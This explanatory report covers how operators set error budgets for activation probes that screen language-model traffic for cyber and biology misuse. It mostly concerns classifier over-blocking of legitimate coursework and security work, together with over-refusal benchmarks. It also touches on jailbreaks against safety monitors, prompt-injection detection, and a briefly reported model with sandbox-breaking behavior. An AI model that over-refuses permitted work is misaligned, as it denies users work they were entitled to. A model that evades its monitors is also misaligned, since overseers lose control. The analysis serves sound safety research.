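# Setting Asymmetric Error Budgets for Activation Probes That Detect Harmful Content

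## How a probe's score becomes a decision, and the two ways it can be wrong

Companies that run large language models screen their use for harmful content, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. One screening tool is the activation probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, rather than on the text itself. The probe gives each exchange between a user and the model a score, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Wherever the company sets the threshold, some harmless exchanges will usually score above it and some harmful ones below. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also interrupts more legitimate users. An error budget specifies how much of each error the company will accept, and it is asymmetric when it treats the two errors differently.

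### From activations to an alarm

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token. These vectors, called activations, contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text so far, so a very simple classifier can often use them to detect whether a conversation is about, say, breaking into a computer network.

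The simplest is a linear probe. If *h* is the activation vector at some token, the probe computes

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,  and then  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The first formula multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b* to give *z*. The second formula, the sigmoid, converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1: a *z* of 0 gives 0.5, a *z* of 4 gives about 0.98, and a *z* of −4 gives about 0.02. Training adjusts *w* and *b* on labelled examples until harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low, and leaves the language model unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe of this kind, which joins the activations of all layers into one vector and is part of the system that guards one of Anthropic's Claude models. Some probes are more elaborate, such as the one in *Monitoring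 Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), which has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens.

The probe scores every token, so the developer also needs a rule for combining those scores into one score for the whole exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rules for probes on Google's models. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long harmless document. Taking the maximum over all tokens avoids this, but a single stray high score can then set off an alarm. A compromise is to take the highest average over any short run of neighbouring tokens.

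The system raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds the threshold. Alfano and colleagues show this over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero, rises as the request continues, and triggers the alarm at the first token where it exceeds the threshold.

An alarm triggers an intervention. The system may refuse, stop a reply halfway, steer the model towards a safer answer, switch to a weaker model or send the exchange for a further check. In the system built by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, the probe's alarm only sends the exchange to a larger classifier. During a month-long trial, the probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic, while the system as a whole flagged only 0.05%.

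Timing also affects the decision. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that can run a probe inline, where it can abort a request before the next token appears, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay to the response. The operator must choose whether to let a request through or block it if an inline probe runs out of time, and that setting already favours one kind of error over the other.

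### Why developers use probes

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little compute. The alternative is a text monitor, usually a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. A probe reuses activations that the first model had to compute anyway, so it adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the two for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A linear probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of language-model classifiers. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses an illustrative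 0.1% of the guarded model's compute for a probe, against roughly 25% for a filter built on a smaller Claude model.

Counting arithmetic operations somewhat understates a probe's overhead, because scores have to travel between processors and replies may have to wait for them. In a live serving setup measured by Alfano and colleagues, the probe cut output by 0.6% when it had an extra graphics processor to itself and by up to 8% when it shared one with the model. With 64 simultaneous users on the shared processor, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. This overhead is still low enough to monitor every token of every conversation, which few operators could do with a second large model.

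### The two errors and how to count them

A false alarm is a harmless item that the monitor flags, and a missed detection is a harmful item that it does not flag. Most other measures are ratios built from the counts of these two errors, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags.
- The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags. One minus this is the miss rate.
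- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that it flags, harmful or not.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that really is harmful, whatever the monitor does.

An operator can read the flag rate from a log without judging which flags were correct. The 0.05% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report is a flag rate, which is close to the FPR only when harmful traffic is rare. The FPR and the detection rate both require labels, and both depend on which items are counted, so an FPR means little unless the reader knows which harmless traffic it describes. The harmless items that cause the most trouble are hard negatives, which resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw. At the same threshold, the probe they selected flagged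 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives.

In practice, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the prevalence of harmful content. Suppose a monitor screens one million exchanges, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90%. It would correctly flag about 90 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

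| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Of its roughly 1,090 alarms, then, only about 8% are right. Nothing has gone wrong with the monitor: it errs on one harmless exchange in a thousand, but there are ten thousand times as many harmless exchanges as harmful ones. In general, with prevalence π,

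precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × FPR).

The formula also shows that, in this example, lowering the FPR improves precision much more than raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from about 8% to 9%, while cutting the FPR tenfold, to 0.01%, lifts it to 47%. If harmful exchanges were more common, at one in a hundred, 90% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct.

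Test sets usually have a higher proportion of harmful content than the million exchanges above. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. On a test set that is half harmful, the monitor in the table would have a precision of 99.9%. One detector in the study, which uses records of an agent's actions rather than activations, had a precision of 7.6% when attacks made up a more realistic 2% of sessions, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. Changing only the proportion of hard negatives among the harmless sessions moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

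### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

Each threshold gives one FPR and one detection rate. Plotting this pair for every threshold, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number, and research papers quote it more than any other measure of a probe. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) explains that AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is convenient for comparing monitors but does not show how many alarms will be right.

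AUROC can mislead deployment decisions because it weights every part of the FPR axis equally. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 1% will only use the leftmost hundredth of the curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to the area. For example, a monitor that detects nothing until the FPR reaches 5% and everything from there on has an AUROC of 0.95, though it is useless at a 1% FPR. A monitor that detects 80% of harmful items with no false alarms, then improves in a straight line to 100% at an FPR of 100%, would be useful to this operator despite its lower AUROC of 0.90.

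Real monitors can come close to the invented one. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in a document it had just read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The sample is small, two cases short of the study's own minimum, and part of the gap between the two results arises because the AUROC counted single attempts while the alarm test counted cases of up to ten attempts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a less extreme result. Its best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across test sets but caught only about 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% FPR, compared with about 55% for a large language model given suitable instructions.

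Comparisons between monitors can mislead for the same reason. On a set of isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe of Alfano and colleagues had the highest AUROC of six monitors, at 0.962. On the part of the curve below a 10% FPR, however, all three language-model classifiers in the comparison scored higher than the probe, though the smallest of those leads is within sampling error. On long sessions of agent work, which resemble its training data, the probe led on that restricted measure as well. AUROC alone therefore cannot show which monitor is better at low FPRs, but these results don't show that probes generally fail there. The same problem occurs outside harm detection. *SPARC* (2026), a study of recognising authors from transcribed speech, compared two language models with AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.789. At a 0.1% FPR, they detected 12.1% and 1.1% of true matches, respectively. Some of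 that difference may arise because one model gave coarser scores.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have a lot of room to improve at a low FPR. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) started with probes that had an AUROC of 97.4% and changed how they combine evidence across a conversation, which raised the detection rate at a 1% FPR by 35.55%.

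One remedy is to report the detection rate at the intended FPR, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that measuring at a single point was too noisy. They instead used the area under the curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, with FPR on a logarithmic axis so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This measure is better suited to deployment, although the monitor in the worked example is at the edge of that range and still produces eleven false alarms for each correct detection.

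### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers often call choosing a threshold "calibration". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, for instance, "calibrated" classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, by picking the threshold at which the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations. "Threshold setting" is a plainer name, and it avoids confusion with two other ideas.

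A probe's scores are calibrated as probabilities if they match how often exchanges are harmful, so that about 80% of exchanges scoring 0.8 are harmful. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were poorly calibrated and consistently scored the stakes too low. This doesn't matter to an operator who only needs to keep the FPR under a limit, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. It matters when someone reads the score as a probability and uses it to weigh the consequences of a decision. Scores can also mislead when harmful content is much rarer in traffic than in training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on prompts split evenly between harmful and harmless, a common arrangement. A score of 0.99 that is an accurate probability on such a mixture corresponds to only about a 1% chance of harm in traffic where one exchange in 10,000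 is harmful, even if both kinds of exchange look just as they did in training.

Classification calibration is a property of the function that training minimises. The number of errors changes in whole-number steps, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so developers minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. For probes this is usually cross-entropy, which penalises a wrong score more heavily the more confident it is. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it, with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors. Such a loss need not produce scores that work as probabilities, and it does not determine the FPR.

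### What an error budget specifies

An operator sets an error budget by choosing which error to cap or penalize, at what level, and over what unit. Gao writes out both forms. With a cap, the operator chooses the threshold that detects the most harm while keeping the FPR at or below a fixed limit. With penalties, the operator assigns a benefit to detections and a penalty to false alarms, then chooses the threshold with the highest net benefit after subtracting the cost of running the monitor. The operator can also cap the miss rate instead and minimize false alarms within that limit.

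The unit is the easiest part of a false-alarm budget to leave out. It may be a token, an exchange, a whole session or a user's month of activity, and a 1% limit means something different for each. Alfano and colleagues cap the share of harmless sessions with any alarm at 1% or 5%, depending on the test, reasoning that a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. To set a threshold, an engineer needs a budget such as "flag at most 1% of harmless coding sessions, and within that limit catch as many harmful ones as possible", rather than just "a 1% false-alarm budget".

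Any cap on an error rate also implies something about how bad false alarms are relative to misses. An operator who runs the monitor from the worked example, which may flag at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges, accepts about eleven false alarms for every harmful exchange caught. This makes sense only if catching one harmful exchange matters more than avoiding eleven interruptions of people who did nothing wrong.

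## What a false alarm costs

The harm a false alarm does depends mainly on what the system does next. An alarm that only sends an exchange to a second classifier may delay the reply by a fraction of a second, but one that stops an AI agent partway through a long task can waste an afternoon's work. Suppose one monitor flags 1% of harmless exchanges and each flag delays the user by half a second, while another flags 0.1% and each flag causes half an hour of rework. Averaged over all harmless exchanges, the user loses 0.005 seconds with the first monitor and 1.8 seconds with the second, which is 360 times as much despite the second monitor's lower FPR.

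### What each intervention takes from the user

A false alarm does the least harm when it only triggers a second check that the user never sees. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5, released to the general public in June 2026, screens for cyberattacks with a probe backed by a second classifier, a design modelled on the company's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. If the second classifier overrules the probe, the false alarm has only used some compute and perhaps made the user wait briefly.

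If the system blocks the exchange, Fable 5 usually hands the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting loss in quality varies widely by task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known software vulnerability from a description, Anthropic measured 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. On a test of writing working exploits for the Firefox browser, the scores were 88.4% and 8.8%. A user whom the monitor wrongly moves to Opus 4.8 would hardly notice the change when reproducing known vulnerabilities, but would lose nearly all of the model's ability to write working Firefox exploits.

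After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The original request may then trigger the classifiers again because it is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed may trigger them. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests it blocks before any output, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

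Refusals and stopped sessions are more disruptive. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API get no fallback by default, so a flagged request fails and their software receives a reason code. This is a nuisance in a chat window, but an agent may have been working for an hour when a request fails, and one failure can stop the larger job that depends on it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

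With a steered answer, the system changes the model's activations while it writes, so that the reply becomes safer or less useful. The user still gets a reply, but may rely on it without knowing it was weakened. This can be worse than a refusal, because a user who knows the request was refused can rephrase it, complain or go elsewhere.

### Claude Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company accepting false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, even though it expected many false alarms. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. A biologist who was sent to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than under that delay, having used Opus 4.8 the day before.

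Anthropic calls the deliberate overshoot a safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company knowingly sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It serves partly as a buffer against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. A weak jailbreak may get a user into the margin but no further, and the requests there are mostly harmless.

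At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards together flagged less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers people who do very different work. Someone who used Fable 5 for accounting might never have seen a fallback, while a biology student could hardly avoid one. A journalist at Understanding AI triggered a fallback by asking "What is protein?" (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

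Anthropic soon widened the margin in one area. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to show how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. It then added a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Programmers therefore faced more false alarms so that Fable 5 would refuse help an attacker could have got from other models, but the suspension had shown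 that a miss could lead to every user losing access.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) report further cuts from two later releases, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

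| Change | What Anthropic counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026, biology | biology fallbacks across its products | about 85% |
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5 | about 60% |
| Fable 5.2, cybersecurity | blocks in claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, compared with Fable 5.1 | about 60% |
| Fable 5.2, biology | blocks in the same three products, compared with Fable 5.1 | about 40% |

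These percentages cover different products, so it is doubtful that they can be multiplied. If they can, then by November biology users were seeing about 9% as many blocks as at launch, and security users about 16%. Most of the launch alarms were evidently avoidable within five months.

Not all of these percentages measure false alarms. The August announcement gives 85% as the reduction in all biology fallbacks, right or wrong, but Anthropic later describes the same figure as a reduction in alarms on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. In cybersecurity, part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often could not do. Such a change removes alarms without making the classifier better at distinguishing allowed from forbidden work. The margin also remains, since Anthropic's system card for Fable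 5.1 says that its cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

Anthropic has been much less specific about misses. It says only that the rewritten biology classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, meaning research that could be used for good or harm. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but neither statement gives a miss rate. For cybersecurity, at least one count is available from launch, when the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a browser exploitation benchmark, after 27 turns on average. Without a comparable figure for biology, an outsider cannot tell whether the August rewrite produced a better classifier or reduced false alarms partly by missing more harmful content.

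The biology episode is also evidence about the effects of false alarms rather than about probes. Anthropic says that a probe on activations does the first screening for cyber misuse, but it describes the biology classifiers only as smaller automated AI systems trained from written rules. Even in cybersecurity, users experience the combined decision of the probe and the second classifier, so the published reductions do not show how often the probe alone is wrong.

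### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard of a different kind, which worked without telling the user. It targeted requests to help build frontier language models, for instance by designing the systems that train them. The system card, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), originally listed its methods as rewriting the prompt, applying steering vectors or making small adjustments to the model's weights. The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, but a worse one. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and critics' complaint that a tool should either do what a user asks or refuse openly.

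Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be aimed more narrowly and raises very few false alarms (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A longer copy of the statement, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, adds that making the safeguard visible would cause more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

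So Anthropic accepted more false alarms in return for less harm from each one. A budget that capped only the FPR would have favoured the hidden version. The protest suggests that users weigh false alarms differently, and they have some reason to, because secrecy also harms people whom the monitor never flags. If any answer might have been weakened, every researcher in the field has to doubt every disappointing answer, including those among the 99.97% that the safeguard never touched.

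### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually study false alarms as over-refusal. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) contains 80,000 harmless prompts that sound suspicious, which language models produced by rewriting toxic requests. About 1,000 of these are especially hard, and the benchmark also includes 600 prompts that are actually toxic. The tested models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. FalseReject (Zhang et al., 2025), a set of 16,000 harmless but alarming prompts in 44 categories, still found widespread over-refusal among the 29 models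 tested.

These benchmarks were built to test what a model itself declines to answer. They provide little information about a monitor wrapped around the model unless someone runs them on the complete system. For Fable 5, the difference between the model and the complete system is large. Anthropic reports that the underlying model very rarely refuses harmless prompts on topics such as the company's usage policy and user wellbeing. Nearly all the complaints were about the classifiers.

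An independent test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, did examine the complete system. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, taking the first 15 in each of eight subjects. Each question went first to Fable 5 and then to Opus 4.8, each time in a fresh session with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

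| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology questions the tester included. The rates by subject are more informative. The system blocked 71% of the questions in school biology, college chemistry and college medicine combined, and 73% of those in virology, so it barely distinguished ordinary coursework from the field it was meant to guard. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are small, however. The system blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the true rate for those subjects could still be as high as about 8%. The test also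 predates the August rewrite, so its results apply only to the launch configuration.

The zero for computer security is surprising, given how loudly security professionals complained. The French site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that they were frustrated because tasks as simple as analysing code set off the filters. Both can be true, because Anthropic weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards long agentic tasks, which enable large-scale abuse, and an exam question about encryption is very different from those tasks. Over-refusal benchmarks made of single questions could therefore show few or no false alarms for a monitor that constantly interrupts working engineers.

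Other evaluators triggered the safeguards by accident. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index of economically useful work. Evaluators using the API got no answer on flagged tasks and had to either retry on Opus 4.8 or score a failure.

### What steering and fallbacks do to capability

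Benchmark scores offer another way to price an intervention, and researchers have used them mostly to study steering. In its simplest form, steering adds a fixed vector *v* to the activations *h* at some layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024, on 13 open chat models, that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. When they added it, the models refused even harmless requests. Steering at that strength, left on all the time, amounts to an FPR near 100%.

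Milder steering does subtler damage. Later in 2024, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft steered a small model, Phi-3 Mini, by amplifying an internal feature linked to refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better, but its scores on general benchmarks fell, even on questions unrelated to safety. The obvious remedy is to steer only when a probe or similar test raises an alarm. Bruce Lee and colleagues at IBM did this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). Their method compares the activations with a stored pattern for a topic and adds the refusal vector only if they match. AlphaSteer, a 2025 method by Leheng Sheng and colleagues, replaces the on-off gate with a learned transformation that makes the added vector almost zero for harmless prompts and large for harmful ones.

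A gate helps in proportion to its accuracy. If always-on steering lowers a benchmark score by *L* points, steering behind a gate lowers it on average by

FPR × *L*,

provided that the flagged questions are typical of the rest. With *L* at 10 points and an FPR of 1%, the loss is a tenth of a point, which no ordinary benchmark run would detect. But flagged questions are not typical. Suppose that all the false alarms fall in one subject that makes up 2% of the benchmark. Half of that subject's questions are then steered, and its score drops by 5 points while the overall average still drops by a tenth. A developer who reports only the average will conclude that the gate is free.

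The same arithmetic applies to fallbacks, for which Anthropic has published a direct comparison. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark that was not designed to be dangerous, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. This 5-point gap is considerable, and the safeguards probably account for much of it, although some may be noise and some of the interventions may have been on tasks that Anthropic does want to redirect. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, tasks on which the safeguards intervened scored zero.

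### When the blocked work protects people

Most false alarms seem to be only an inconvenience. The user rephrases or waits, while a missed detection could contribute to a catastrophe. Someone who asks Fable 5 about giraffes and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 has lost nothing significant. False alarms are harder to dismiss as inconvenience in fields where the people most likely to trigger the monitor are working to prevent the harms it guards against.

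Cybersecurity is the clearest example. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. It blocks the most dangerous, such as writing ransomware, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in that category. It also blocks high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, in which a hired expert tries to break into a client's network to find its weaknesses. It allows some low-risk dual-use work but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. The classifiers are not meant to block anything in the last category, benign work such as log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works, and Anthropic describes any blocks there as likely false alarms. These can interrupt an analyst who is responding to a break-in and has little time to rephrase a request.

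A comparison reported by Pogorelec gives some idea of how much protection is at stake. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. A defender limited to the weaker model may leave a similar share of flaws unpatched, and an attacker with a different tool may find them. The figure is only a rough guide, because rediscovering published bugs is easier than finding new ones. But it shows why Anthropic regards finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities as a net benefit to security, and why it later allowed Fable 5.1 to do it.

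In biology, protective and dangerous work can be almost the same, so a classifier that blocks the dangerous work will tend to block the protective work too. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of research on toxins in snake venom. In one of Anthropic's own tests, described in the system card, six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert and using Mythos 5, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a very small sample, and the graders' estimate can't replace a control group. Although the exercise was about protecting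 a food supply, Anthropic also counted it as its strongest single sign that the model might help someone develop a novel weapon.

In medicine, the harm from false alarms falls somewhere in between. Before August, the classifiers often flagged questions about symptoms and lab results, but a patient whose question fell back to an Opus model still got an answer from a capable system. Each false alarm probably did little harm, but very many people were affected. The harm is greater in drug development, for which Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable, even after the rewrite.

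False alarms can also drive users away from the operator, which may reduce safety. A founder whose company routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If those users move to a model with weaker monitoring, the false alarms will have reduced the share of traffic that anyone screens carefully.

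### Fallbacks and trusted access

Anthropic replies that a well-designed system can keep a wide safety margin while ensuring that each false alarm does little harm. Fallbacks, which send blocked requests to a weaker model, partly achieve this. They work best when the weaker model is nearly as good, and they become more useful as that model improves. In June, a blocked biology question went to Opus 4.8, and now it goes to Opus 5, which is stronger. Fallbacks help much less with work at the limit of the best model's abilities, which is the work people want that model for.

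Anthropic offers trusted access for that work. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers to its Life Sciences Verification Program, and those who pass the vetting can use Mythos with safeguards fitted to their field. Vetting helps because a penetration tester and a criminal may type exactly the same request, and then no monitor can tell them apart from the text or the activations. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and vetting supplies that information from outside the conversation.

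Moving legitimate users to a trusted programme also reduces the number of legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one on the public model, without a change to the threshold. Suppose the public model receives 1,000 requests for penetration testing, of which 10 come from attackers. Blocking all 1,000 stops 99 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If 900 of the legitimate requests move to the trusted programme, blocking the remaining 100 stops only 9 for each malicious one.

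How much this helps depends on who is admitted. When Fable 5.1 came out, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. By November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) described both programmes as recently expanded, and business customers outside the cyber programme could use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities. That covers much of what a company's security team needs. It is less useful to a student, a volunteer who maintains open-source software or a small laboratory abroad. They may have no institution to vouch for them, and the public classifiers will go on blocking their work. A false alarm does them about as much harm as it did before the programmes existed, and an operator who assumes that trusted access has removed that harm will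 set the threshold too low.

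## What a missed detection costs, and why the miss rate is hard to know

A user whom the monitor wrongly blocks usually notices and often complains. Nobody complains about a missed detection, so the operator learns of it late or never. The harm from a missed detection also varies far more from case to case than the harm from a wrongful block. Most harmful requests that get through lead to nothing, because the user was only curious or lacked the skill to act on the answer, but a very few could contribute to a catastrophe. An operator therefore has to estimate separately how often the monitor misses and how much harm a miss does.

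Suppose, with invented figures, that one in every million misses does $100 billion of damage and the rest do $100 each. The average miss then costs about $100,100, and the worst case accounts for 99.9% of that. An operator who had somehow recorded 100,000 misses would have a 90% chance of having seen none of the $100 billion misses. In that case, the recorded average would be $100, a thousand times too low.

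Some real misses lie between these extremes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Those misses caused almost no known damage, but few people would want to assume that the next ones will be harmless.

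### The case for weighting misses heavily

The argument for accepting many false alarms to avoid one miss rests on three premises: the harm is severe, the model adds real help, and the monitor is the barrier that matters. Together they give the expected cost of a miss:

cost = *H* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *s*

Here *H* is the damage if the misuse succeeds, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without the model's answer, and *s* is the chance that no other safeguard stops the misuse. If success would do $10 trillion of damage, the answer raises the chance of success by one in a hundred million, and other safeguards stop half of such attempts, then a miss costs $50,000 on average.

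Estimates of severity are easiest to defend in biology. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and that a novel pathogen could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19 did. The blogger thezvi (2026) discusses these estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The objection is that such a catastrophe needs several unlikely steps in a row. Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one actor. Anthropic's overall estimates, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, correspond to ten such actors. thezvi thinks the figures are too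 low given the historical record, especially for accidental release.

Even so, the premise can hold when the probability is low. At 1 in 50 per decade, an event the size of COVID-19 would still mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The width of Anthropic's range is a more serious difficulty. Its two ends differ by a factor of 400, and that uncertainty carries over to any cost an operator assigns to a miss. The estimates also concern novel biological weapons, so they don't justify weighting a missed phishing email as heavily.

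On the second premise, *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model can save even experts substantial time and has probably crossed the company's CB-1 threshold. Crossing it means the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A sceptic can reply that saving time is different from making something possible. thezvi is not very worried by a study of 2025 models that measured a 1.42-fold uplift, because AI speeds up most mental work. His main worry is people gaining abilities they did not have at all.

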